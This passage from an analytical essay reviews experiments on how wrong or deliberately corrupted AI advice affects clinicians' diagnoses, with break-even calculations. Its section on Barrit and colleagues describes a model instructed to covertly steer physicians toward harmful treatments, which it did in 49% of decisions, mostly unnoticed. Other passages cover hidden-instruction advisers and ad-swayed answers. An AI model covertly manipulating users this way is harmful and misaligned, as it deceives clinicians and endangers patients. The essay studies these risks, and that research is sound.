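But they varied only the label. Human experts had checked that the wrong diagnoses were plausible, while a real AI can make mistakes that no radiologist would make, which may or may not be easier to spot. Doctors also get advice from colleagues and software in different circumstances. As Gaube and colleagues point out, doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and then they discuss it. Software can show its answer for every patient before the doctor has looked at anything, and most of it gives the doctor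 no way to discuss the answer.

I would not read the experiment as a reason to worry less about AI.

If a second radiologist already gives an opinion on every case, a hospital should use that radiologist's advice, mistakes included, as the baseline for judging the AI's advice.

### How often the advice is wrong, and what readers expect

The sham AI of Bernstein and colleagues was wrong on 13% of images. The AI's error rate was 25% for Gaube and colleagues, 27% for Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 30% in Dratsch's main set and 47% in the test set of Taib and colleagues. Sánchez objects that 12 errors in 40 far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use. However, high error rates limit how many images each radiologist must read. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, each would have to read 240 mammograms to see 12 errors.

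A high error rate increases the total loss of accuracy. Suppose wrong suggestions lower accuracy by 30 percentage points on the cases where they appear. Accuracy across all cases then falls by 9 points if 30% of suggestions are wrong, and by 1.5 points if 5% are. A hospital should therefore look for the loss per wrong suggestion and multiply it by its own tool's error rate.

However, the loss per wrong suggestion may also depend on the error rate, and probably falls as errors become more common, because readers who keep seeing errors become wary. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues set the error rate at 27%, and made most of the errors small, because they feared that more or larger errors would lead radiologists to distrust the suggestions entirely. If a tool errs only once in 50 cases, readers may be much less prepared for the error.

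Readers' expectations also depend on how the experiment begins. Sánchez describes Dratsch's ten opening mammograms as a way to establish the system's credibility. Someone who starts with no opinion about a tool and recognizes that its first ten suggestions are all correct should expect the next one to be correct with a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. In the next 40 mammograms, 70% of the suggestions were correct. Kim and colleagues similarly showed their readers five correct examples, with the open aim of building trust.

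This may be realistic, because a tool that a department has used for a year will have been right many more than ten times in a row. An experiment with an unfamiliar tool could well underestimate how readily people follow a familiar one. We don't know how much the opening phase contributed to Dratsch's results, because every reader went through it. Merely telling people what to think of AI seems to do little. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some radiologists videos that praised medical AI, criticized it or did both, and found no significant difference in errors.

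### Advice before or after the reader's own answer

The skin raters committed to a diagnosis before they saw the advice, whereas Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the AI's marks first. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compares the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists examining X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the image, and the other eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's.

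On findings that experts seldom disagree about, the AI-first group was right 62% of the time when the AI was wrong, and the clinician-first group 66%. When the AI was right, the figures were 96% and 94%. One would expect this pattern if seeing the advice first pulls people towards it, but chance could easily have produced the difference between 62% and 66%, which have standard errors of two and four points respectively. The clinician-first group hardly used the advice. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, or 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed.

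The order also determines what researchers can count. If clinicians answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can record each harmful reversal. An AI-first experiment has no initial answer to reverse, so researchers cannot calculate the loss unless they also collect a separate reading made without advice.

| Design choice | What it inflates or hides | How that shows in the results |
|---|---|---|
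| Comparing wrong advice with right advice | Adds the gain from right advice to the loss from wrong advice | Differences of 37 to 60 points in Dratsch and colleagues, with an unknown loss |
| Comparing wrong advice with no advice, always in that order | Isolates the loss, but mixes in practice | A loss of 25 to 33 points in Bernstein and colleagues; better specificity despite false prompts in Taib and colleagues |
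| Making many suggestions wrong | Inflates the total damage; may hide how much a rare error misleads | Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues stopped at 27% to avoid distrust |
| Opening with correct suggestions only | Probably inflates trust in a new tool, less so in a familiar one | All readers in Dratsch and colleagues had this phase, so its effect is unknown |
| Showing the advice first | Hides individual reversals; may inflate the loss | 62% correct against 66% in *Who Goes First?*, within chance |
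| Counting every rejection of wrong advice as correct | Hides new mistakes | About 50% "correct" among the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues |

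## Testing written advice from language models

The wrong suggestions in the skin, mammography and chest X-ray experiments were only a row of percentages, a category or the name of a disease. A language model's advice about the same patient can run to several paragraphs. For the dark patch on the shoulder, a model might write that it is probably a benign keratosis, list the features that support this, mention melanoma as less likely and recommend another photograph in six months. The list of features could be accurate even if the diagnosis is wrong and waiting six months is dangerous. Researchers who want to corrupt such advice have to choose which part to change. If the clinician can reply, the researchers also have to decide how the model should respond to objections.

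### What the explanation adds

An explanation can expose a mistake in AI advice or make it more convincing. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

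| Form of the advice | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists gave GPT-4's first diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short justifications | 65% | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

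Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance would produce. Spitzer and colleagues think it helped because radiologists could follow the argument and notice where it failed, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often when it came with full reasoning as when it came with almost none. When the diagnosis was right, they agreed with it in 90.8% of cases if the reasoning was also right and in 94.0% if the reasoning was wrong, which suggests they were not checking the steps carefully. Some of the gain probably came from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, although the step-by-step form still did better in a regression that accounts for this.

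The last column of the table is based on four to seven wrong diagnoses per form, and the set of cases differed between forms. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes as GPT-4 without reading its advice.

References may be more persuasive than reasoning. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment with the language model CORA, resistance to wrong advice was 92% when the answer had no supporting citation and 35% when it had one. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident prose makes clinicians more likely to accept a machine's mistakes, but found no study that tested this directly. A direct test would give some clinicians a wrong diagnosis as a bare label and others the same diagnosis in fluent, confident prose.

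### Advice that is partly wrong

Counting how often people resist wrong advice is easy when the advice is a single diagnosis, but harder when most of the advice is correct. The University of Oxford (2026) describes an experiment in which members of the public asked chatbots about medical scenarios and often got good and poor recommendations in the same reply, which made it hard for them to work out what to do.

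Doctors have the knowledge to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, but don't always do so. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, according to a summary by epocrates. Someone editing a draft may read mainly to check whether it sounds right, which is a different task from making a diagnosis. The study had no group that wrote its own replies, so we can't tell how many errors these physicians would have made without the drafts.

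### Three flawed recommendations out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026, *NEJM AI*) reports the best-known experiment with planted errors in a language model's diagnostic advice. The experiment ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes.

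The researchers randomly assigned 44 physicians to two equal groups. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations for six vignettes, while the other could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six. Using the AI was optional, and all the physicians could use ordinary diagnostic resources. About 70% of each group consulted the AI, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

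Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the scoring. Participants named three possible diagnoses with findings for and against each, then the diagnosis they thought most likely, then up to three next steps. Most items were worth one point, but the choice of most likely diagnosis was worth 18 if it was the best answer and nine if it was a reasonable alternative.

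| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six | Plain difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The 14-point difference that most accounts of the trial quote is an adjusted estimate, from a statistical model that allows for other differences between the groups. It is larger than the raw difference between the two averages, so the group with planted errors presumably had some advantage on the factors the model adjusted for, such as more skilled physicians or easier vignettes among those they finished. The raw difference lies well within the confidence interval, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment.

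The weights in the score matter more. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), which the researchers registered before the trial began, gave the most likely diagnosis only two points. If a physician lists one finding for and one against each diagnosis, that is two of 23 points, compared with 18 of 30 under the scheme in the MedPath copy. An error that changes the final diagnosis but leaves the rest of the answer intact lowers the score much more under the heavier weighting. The heavier weighting is defensible, because treatment depends mainly on the final diagnosis, and the result for that diagnosis alone is in the same direction.

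Both differences are averages over all six vignettes, but only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed vignettes was about 28 points for the reasoning score and 37 for the most likely diagnosis. The second figure is almost the same as the 37.5 points by which non-radiologists in Gaube's study did worse with wrong advice than with right advice. If the roughly 30% of physicians who never consulted the AI were unaffected, those who did consult it lost about 40 points in reasoning score on the flawed vignettes. These estimates could be somewhat high, because a physician who noticed one planted error might have become suspicious of good recommendations too, and lost points on those.

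The scores also varied more in the group with planted errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7 in the other group. One would expect this if some physicians did very badly on some of the flawed vignettes and others ignored the advice.

### The group that was missing

Both groups in the trial received AI advice, so the 14-percentage-point difference between them combines a gain from correct advice with a loss from corrupted advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how large each effect was. The same is true of the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. A newsletter by Patel therefore misdescribes the trial's result as "a 14-percentage-point reduction from AI exposure".

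Based on the plain averages, physicians would have scored about 62% on the flawed vignettes if they did as well as the other group on the rest. If they would have scored 80% without advice, unaltered advice raised their score by 5 points and flawed advice lowered it by 18. If they would have scored only 50%, unaltered advice raised it by 35 points and even flawed advice raised it by 12. Flawed advice could help because written advice with a wrong main diagnosis can still contain a sensible list of findings and tests, and can remind a physician of a disease they had not considered.

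An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did have a group without AI. Physicians in that trial averaged 42.6% with ordinary resources and 71.4% when they could also use a language model. Physicians with an uncorrupted model scored 71.4% in the earlier trial and 84.9% in the later one, so the scores are clearly not on the same scale. The 42.6% therefore can't be used directly as the missing baseline to show that AI with half its recommendations corrupted still beats no AI. Raising it by the 13.5-point difference between the trials gives about 56%, still a little below 62%. This estimate is crude, but it makes it unsafe to assume that the physicians with flawed advice would have done better alone.

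### Automation bias or just wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not automation bias. Doctors also diagnose less accurately after reading a mistaken referral letter or a mislabelled blood result, and their attitude to machines doesn't explain those errors.

The objection seems right about what the trial measured. Automation bias is a failure to check, and a lower score doesn't show whether anyone checked. A physician who compared the planted diagnosis with the vignette, looked it up and still found it convincing would lose as many points as one who copied it.

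To show that it matters whether advice comes from a machine, researchers would have to give a third group the same errors and attribute them to a colleague. Gaube and colleagues did this for chest X-rays and detected no effect of the stated source on accuracy. An older experiment also fits the objection. According to the review *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, physicians in that experiment were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones, regardless of which kind they saw first.

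Following the AI may have been sensible. If a physician is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, then only the AI is right in 36% of cases (0.9 × 0.4) and only the physician is right in 6% (0.1 × 0.6). When exactly one of them is right, it is the AI 86% of the time, so a physician with no particular reason to doubt a recommendation does well to follow it. Doing so failed in the trial because the researchers had corrupted half of the recommendations, which the physicians could not have known in advance.

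But the objection doesn't rule out automation bias. The registration describes the planted errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. The physicians had reference material and more than 12 minutes per vignette. In a later trial by the same team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians scored higher when doubtful recommendations came with warnings. So some physicians in the first trial probably accepted errors they could have caught.

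A hospital can mostly measure the harm from wrong advice without settling the dispute over why doctors follow it, but the reason matters when choosing a remedy. If doctors aren't checking the advice, getting them to check should help. If they check it and still find it convincing, the hospital needs a more accurate tool or another source of information.

### When the clinician talks back

The physicians in Qazi's study read recommendations that the researchers had prepared, but when clinicians converse with a model, their own words also influence its advice. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this with 61 difficult published cases and 21 configurations of eight language models. They first asked each model for possible diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone. Then they added a clinician's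 reasoning and asked again, telling the model to do its own analysis.

When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models' lists contained it 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they repeated the clinician's suggestions. When the clinician's list lacked the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o, the model in Qazi's trial, included it 29.8 points less often. GPT-4o also repeated 90% of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters thought could cause severe harm. Newer models with more computation for reasoning were generally less susceptible, and one configuration of Gemini 3 Pro showed no such drop.

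A clinician who asks such a model for a second opinion may therefore get their own opinion back, better worded. Suppose the clinician types that a patch on the shoulder looks like a harmless keratosis and asks what to do next. If the model describes a keratosis, its agreement is weak evidence for the diagnosis, though it could easily feel like confirmation. An experiment with prepared errors doesn't capture this problem, because the mistake always starts with the AI.

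The AI's influence can also build up over time. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians received the AI's suggestions while they were still gathering information and forming hypotheses. An early suggestion can affect which question the physician asks next, and the answer affects the next suggestion. An early mistake may lead to a wrong test and then a wrong treatment, each of which looks reasonable given the step before.

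### An assistant instructed to mislead

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested how far a conversational AI can mislead physicians when someone has set it up to do so. The 225 physicians, from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, all worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain and nerve conditions. They made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymized cases with the help of an AI assistant.

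Every physician used the same model under two conditions without knowing it. The researchers had instructed the model to guide physicians towards correct options in the aligned condition and to steer them covertly towards harmful ones in the adversarial condition. Experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

| | Aligned AI | Adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
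| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Neither correct nor one of the harmful targets | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The first two rows cover 2,485 decision points, and the third is calculated by subtraction. The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (confidence interval 43 to 51). Clinical experience did not clearly protect against harmful decisions.

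Steering worked much better on some physicians than on others. If the decision points were split evenly between the conditions, each physician faced five or six with the adversarial AI. If each of those carried an independent 49% chance of a harmful decision, only about six of the 225 physicians would have made no harmful decisions, but 35 made none. Some physicians may have been harder to steer. Physicians who rejected one bad suggestion may also have become more careful about the next, while those who accepted one became easier to steer after that.

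Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. The others who reported something unusual might have had only a vague impression that the assistant was not very good.

Laypeople don't seem to notice corrupted advice either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases or personal problems. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. When people asked about purchases, these advisers shifted their preferences by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79% to 87% of users called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser.

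### Why 49% is a worst case

Barrit and colleagues conclude that physicians' expertise and decision-making authority alone cannot make conversational AI safe. Their data strongly support this for an AI that someone has deliberately turned against its users, but don't show how often physicians would make harmful decisions with an ordinary assistant that sometimes makes mistakes. Yesil (2026), in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions*, also distinguishes the experiment's intentional steering from errors that arise in normal work.

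An ordinary mistake may point to a harmful, useless or slightly inferior treatment, whereas the adversarial model promoted options that experts had picked because they were harmful. An ordinary model may also drop its mistake when the physician mentions a conflicting finding, or contradict itself two questions later. A model instructed to mislead keeps steering the physician towards the same choice. A hospital that multiplied the 49% by its own tool's error rate would therefore probably overestimate the expected harm from ordinary errors.

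The aligned condition was also unusual, because the researchers had told the model where to lead the physicians, in effect giving it the correct answers. With an everyday assistant, presumably more than 2% of decisions would be harmful. The study therefore compared two extremes. Measuring ordinary error would require a group with an uninstructed assistant, and measuring the harm relative to no AI would require a group that worked without one.

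Commercial influence lies somewhere between a mistake and sabotage. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written cases. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers recommending the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The test measured the models' answers, not doctors' decisions, but a bias of this size could be hard to spot in a single conversation, particularly if the advertised drug is a reasonable choice.

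Language models can give dangerous answers even when no one has steered them to. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, cite NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 clinical cases in which between 8.9% and 24.5% of answers, depending on the model, had the potential to cause severe harm. A hospital can use these rates to estimate roughly how often a physician might receive such an answer, but not how often the physician would catch it.

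Evidence from real clinics is limited but a little more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of PreA, a chatbot that helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. When the researchers used an automatic classifier to identify from the physicians' notes which patients had used the chatbot, it did little better than guessing. They take this as strong evidence that the physicians didn't simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if those assessments mostly matched what the physicians would have written anyway, and in that case we learn little from the trial about how physicians would respond to a wrong assessment.

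## Weighing the gains against the losses

Experiments with corrupted advice measure how much damage a wrong answer does. To decide whether a tool is worth using, a hospital also needs to know how often the tool is wrong and how much its right answers help.

### The net effect of advice

The net effect of advice is the number of wrong answers it corrects minus the number of right answers it spoils. If each bracket below stands for a number of cases, then

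net effect = (AI right, clinician first wrong) × acceptance − (AI wrong, clinician first right) × (1 − resistance)

Chanda and colleagues took the two rates from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues, who call acceptance of correct advice "relative AI reliance" and resistance to wrong advice "relative self-reliance". In the CORA study, acceptance was 110 of 171 (64.3%) and resistance 31 of 48 (64.6%), so the formula gives

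171 × 0.643 − 48 × 0.354 = 110 − 17 = 93

or 12.6 percentage points. The actual rise was 11.8 points, or 87 decisions, because the formula misses the six harmful reversals that happened when CORA was right.

The same counts can look much better or worse depending on the denominator. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested a model called PULSE with five junior endocrinologists. They define the correction rate as the share of all initially wrong diagnoses that the doctor put right, whether or not the AI had the right answer, and it ranged from 35.4% to 47.2%. Their misleading rate is the share of all initially right diagnoses that the doctor overturned. By these definitions, CORA's physicians had a correction rate of 51% (110 of 215) and a misleading rate of only 4.4% (23 of 521). But when CORA contradicted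 a right answer with a wrong one, they accepted the wrong one 35% of the time. The misleading rate depends on how often the AI was wrong in the test, so a buyer needs to know that figure to interpret a claim of "4.4% misled".

The formula must also include the clinician's own first answer, because clinicians and AI systems often make the same mistakes independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, when physicians could see the AI's main suggestion and it was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI ran in the background and its wrong suggestion was hidden from physicians, they still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). Blaming the advice for all 29 matches would therefore greatly overstate its effect. The difference between the two rates could also be due to chance.

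### Six reversals after good advice

Chanda and colleagues don't explain why physicians gave up six right answers that CORA had confirmed. The closest they come is acknowledging that the study can't separate CORA's effect from the effect of thinking again, because every physician answered alone first and with CORA second. It is only a guess, but some physicians may also have read a cited passage, found that it didn't support the answer they and CORA had both given, and started to doubt a correct choice.

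Such reversals seem to be rare. They make up six of the 473 decisions (1.3%) in which both were right at first. In a study of skin images, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), the figure was six of 2,853 (0.2%). The dermatologists in that study only had to place each lesion on a scale from benign to malignant, which leaves fewer ways to change a right answer to a wrong one than a multiple-choice question does.

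Neither reliance rate includes these cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which uses the same two rates, leaves out decisions without initial disagreement because they don't clearly show whether someone relied on the system. That is reasonable for measuring reliance, but it can hide a few errors. Küper and colleagues avoid this by reporting the counts for all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Other researchers would do well to report these counts too, especially since, according to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), little research has examined whether these measures hold up across fields.

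If physicians lost six right answers by reconsidering, they might also have made some of the 110 corrections that way. But in the 44 decisions where both CORA and the physician were wrong at first, the physician never ended with the right answer. So physicians seldom found the right answer on a second look unless CORA showed it to them. This is only a partial check, because those 44 questions were probably hard and the physicians had a wrong suggestion in front of them.

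### How often the AI could be wrong

The break-even error rate is the share of wrong AI answers at which the losses cancel the gains. Write G for the gain per right AI answer and L for the loss per wrong one. CORA gave 644 right answers and 92 wrong ones, so

G = 110 / 644 = 0.171 and L = 17 / 92 = 0.185

If a share e of the AI's answers is wrong, the net effect per answer is (1 − e) × G − e × L. This is zero when

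e = G / (G + L) = 0.171 / 0.356 = 48%

Subtracting the six unexplained reversals from the gains lowers the break-even error rate to 47%. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions, well below that rate. The same calculation with the skin raters' median gain of 9.5 points and median loss of 6.3 points gives about 60%, but this estimate is very rough because it uses medians.

The break-even error rate of 48% is also imprecise, because the estimate of resistance behind it comes from only 48 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of 51.0% to 78.4%. With everything else fixed, the lower end of that interval gives a break-even error rate of 40% and the upper end gives 60%.

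One reason to expect the true figure to be in the lower part of that range is that CORA's errors tended to fall on questions that people also found hard. The physicians got 73% of the questions right when CORA did, but only 52% when CORA was wrong. A worse AI would presumably also fail on some easier questions, where physicians have more right answers to lose. If its additional errors fell at random on questions CORA answered correctly, the break-even error rate would be about 42%.

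CORA's own error rate might be higher in a clinic. The researchers started with 4,855 questions and drew only from the 2,207 for which CORA's search had found enough relevant material. A hospital has to measure the error rate on its own cases, including those for which the tool finds little to cite.

The study by Küper and colleagues provides a contrast. In 2023 they showed 24 skin images to each of 223 dermatologists, who had 15 years of experience on average. The researchers told the dermatologists that the AI was 80% accurate, and they made five of its 24 answers wrong.

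| | CORA study | Küper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers that were wrong | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Acceptance of correct advice | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 139 of 1,384 (10.0%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 487 of 569 (85.6%) |
| Gain per 100 right AI answers | 17.1 | 3.3 |
| Loss per 100 wrong AI answers | 18.5 | 7.4 |
| Net change in accuracy | +11.8 points | +1.0 point |
| Break-even error rate | 48% | 31% |

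The dermatologists were much harder to mislead than CORA's physicians, yet their break-even error rate is lower. They ignored nearly all of the advice, so they gained very little from correct suggestions to offset the few losses from incorrect ones.

What matters for the break-even error rate is how much more readily clinicians follow right advice than wrong advice. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, gives a formula for a clinician who can't tell the two apart. If the clinician follows the AI with probability R, the AI's accuracy is A and the clinician's own accuracy is p, then

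error of the pair = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p)

This error rate is lower than the clinician's own, 1 − p, exactly when A is greater than p, whatever the value of R. So the AI helps such a clinician if it is the more accurate of the two, and the break-even error rate equals the clinician's own error rate.

That would be 29% for CORA's physicians. Their actual figure is higher because they accepted 64% of the corrections but gave up only 35% of the right answers that CORA contradicted. The dermatologists accepted 10% of the corrections and gave up 14% of the right answers that were contradicted, so their figure of 31% is below their own error rate of 36%.

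The scoring may partly explain the dermatologists' result. They answered on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and Küper and colleagues counted positions from 41 to 60 as wrong whether the lesion was benign or malignant. Suppose a dermatologist sets the slider at 30 and then sees the AI call the lesion malignant. Moving to 41 makes the answer wrong if the lesion is benign, but the dermatologist has to reach 61 to be marked right if it is malignant. A small move could also turn a wrong answer into a right one for someone who started between 41 and 60, so the scoring doesn't work entirely against the AI.

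Many papers report too little to calculate a break-even error rate. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* describes radiologists who used the model DeepSeek-R1 to interpret written findings from brain scans. Of 500 diagnoses, they changed 104 for the better and 24 for the worse, a net gain of 16 percentage points. Calculating how much worse the model could get before the losses outweighed the gains would also require knowing how many of its answers were wrong and how many of the 24 losses followed those wrong answers.

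### Why reliance would change with the error rate

The physicians using CORA received no feedback, and the invitation did not mention that some of its answers were wrong. They could still notice when CORA contradicted something they knew. At its actual error rate, CORA contradicted 9% of the physicians' right answers. At the 42% error rate calculated above, it would contradict about 40% of them, and physicians would be unlikely to keep following it as they had.

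Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react to seeing more errors. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five failures. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. A person who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would break even by bidding 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. That break-even bid falls by 20 cents, while the average bid fell by 6.

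Lay people in other experiments adjusted just as little. Tajima cites one in which people predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. They agreed with the model about 75% of the time when they were told it was 60% accurate, and 82% of the time when they were told it was 95% accurate.

Clinicians might quickly lose trust in an AI that makes errors, but the evidence is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review from June 2026, mentions studies in which trust collapsed after clinicians saw an AI make errors, even though its performance was still within the expected range. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) found a smaller decline. Trust fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale over the session, and only in one of the two sets of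 vignettes. The 59 nurses and nine physicians in the study each judged 21 AI recommendations, 11 of them wrong, and learned after every vignette whether the recommendation had been correct. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%).

This result is worrying for anyone who hopes clinicians will stop using a bad tool. However, the study was a small pilot, and the participants, mostly nurses, never gave their own diagnoses, so we can't tell how many of the 374 acceptances replaced a right answer. Earning points is also not the same as being responsible for a patient.

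A general loss of trust wouldn't necessarily change the break-even error rate. Suppose CORA's physicians became half as willing to follow it, so that acceptance fell to 32% and the share of right answers they gave up fell to 18%. Gains and losses would both halve, and they would still cancel at an error rate of 48%. The break-even rate rises if clinicians get better at picking out the wrong answers, and falls if they start to reject the right ones more than the wrong ones. It isn't clear which would happen with a tool that is wrong nearly half the time. A hospital wouldn't want to run a tool near its break-even rate anyway, since it would be paying for the software and the clinicians' time for no net benefit.

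### Reliance and the citations

Reliance also varied widely within the CORA study, where the error rate was the same for everyone. After seeing CORA's answer, the physicians judged whether each cited passage supported it, then gave their final answer.

| | Physician judged at least one citation supportive | Physician judged none supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
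| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Clinicians made far more corrections when they believed a citation, but they also believed the citation in 15 of the 17 reversals that followed wrong advice. A wrong answer can't have real support, so in those 15 cases the cited passage presumably discussed the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look checkable.

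Relying on the citations was still a fairly good policy on average. Among decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%) when the physician saw support in the citations and in 50 of 75 (67%) when the physician saw none. Gains exceeded losses by 78 decisions in the first group and 15 in the second. The physicians' scepticism in the second group preserved 23 right answers, but it also made them miss 33 corrections.

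The resistance figures come from only 23 and 25 decisions, so their confidence intervals are wide (17.2% to 52.6% with perceived support and 79.2% to 100% without), although they don't overlap. A bigger problem is that the researchers did not assign the support at random. A physician who already half believed CORA's answer may have rated the passage as more supportive because of that belief. The figures therefore establish an association, but we can't infer from them what would happen if a designer removed the citations. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, merely match the topic or contradict them, and by including answers with no citation.

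### When a missed cancer counts more than a biopsy

So far every error has counted the same. For the patient with the dark patch on the shoulder, a needless biopsy means a small wound and some worry, while a missed melanoma can be fatal.

One way to find the relative weight is to ask at what risk of cancer a biopsy becomes worthwhile. At a risk p, leaving the patch alone has an expected harm of p times the harm of a missed cancer. Cutting it out has an expected harm of (1 − p) times the harm of a needless biopsy. At the threshold the two are equal, so

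harm of a missed cancer / harm of a needless biopsy = (1 − p) / p

In the prostate cancer example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a threshold of 20% therefore means that a missed cancer is four times as bad as a needless biopsy. A threshold of 5% would make it 19 times as bad.

In the worst case for CORA, every correction spared someone a needless biopsy and every reversal after wrong advice missed a cancer. The loss L is then multiplied by the weight, which lowers the break-even error rate from 48% to 19% with a weight of 4, and to 5% with a weight of 19. CORA's error rate was 12.5%, so its gains would outweigh its losses with a weight of 4 but not with a weight of 19. The actual questions covered treatment and many topics other than cancer, and some of the corrections may have prevented serious mistakes. If serious cases were equally common among the gains and the losses,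 the weight would cancel out and the break-even error rate would still be 48%.

The PROVE-AI study (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) allows the calculation with real lesions, though for an older AI. It followed 603 lesions that dermatologists had already selected for biopsy to rule out melanoma. After seeing the AI's score, the dermatologists recorded what they would do. All the lesions then went to biopsy anyway, so no wrong choice harmed a patient. With the score, the dermatologists would have skipped the biopsy for four of the 95 melanomas and 171 of the 508 other lesions.

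Compared with taking a biopsy of everything, the weighted net effect is 171 − 4 × weight, in units of needless biopsies avoided:

| Risk at which a biopsy becomes worthwhile | Weight of a missed melanoma | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | +155 |
| 5% | 19 | +95 |
| 2% | 49 | −25 |

If every decision counts equally, the advice looks excellent, with 171 gains and four losses. It still looks good if each loss counts as much as 19 gains. The losses outweigh the gains only when each counts for more than 171/4, or about 43, gains. Marchetti and colleagues, whose analysis also uses the dermatologists' estimates of the probability of melanoma, put this threshold at about 50. The difference is unimportant given the uncertainty in the number of missed melanomas, since a fifth would lower the threshold from 43 to about 34.

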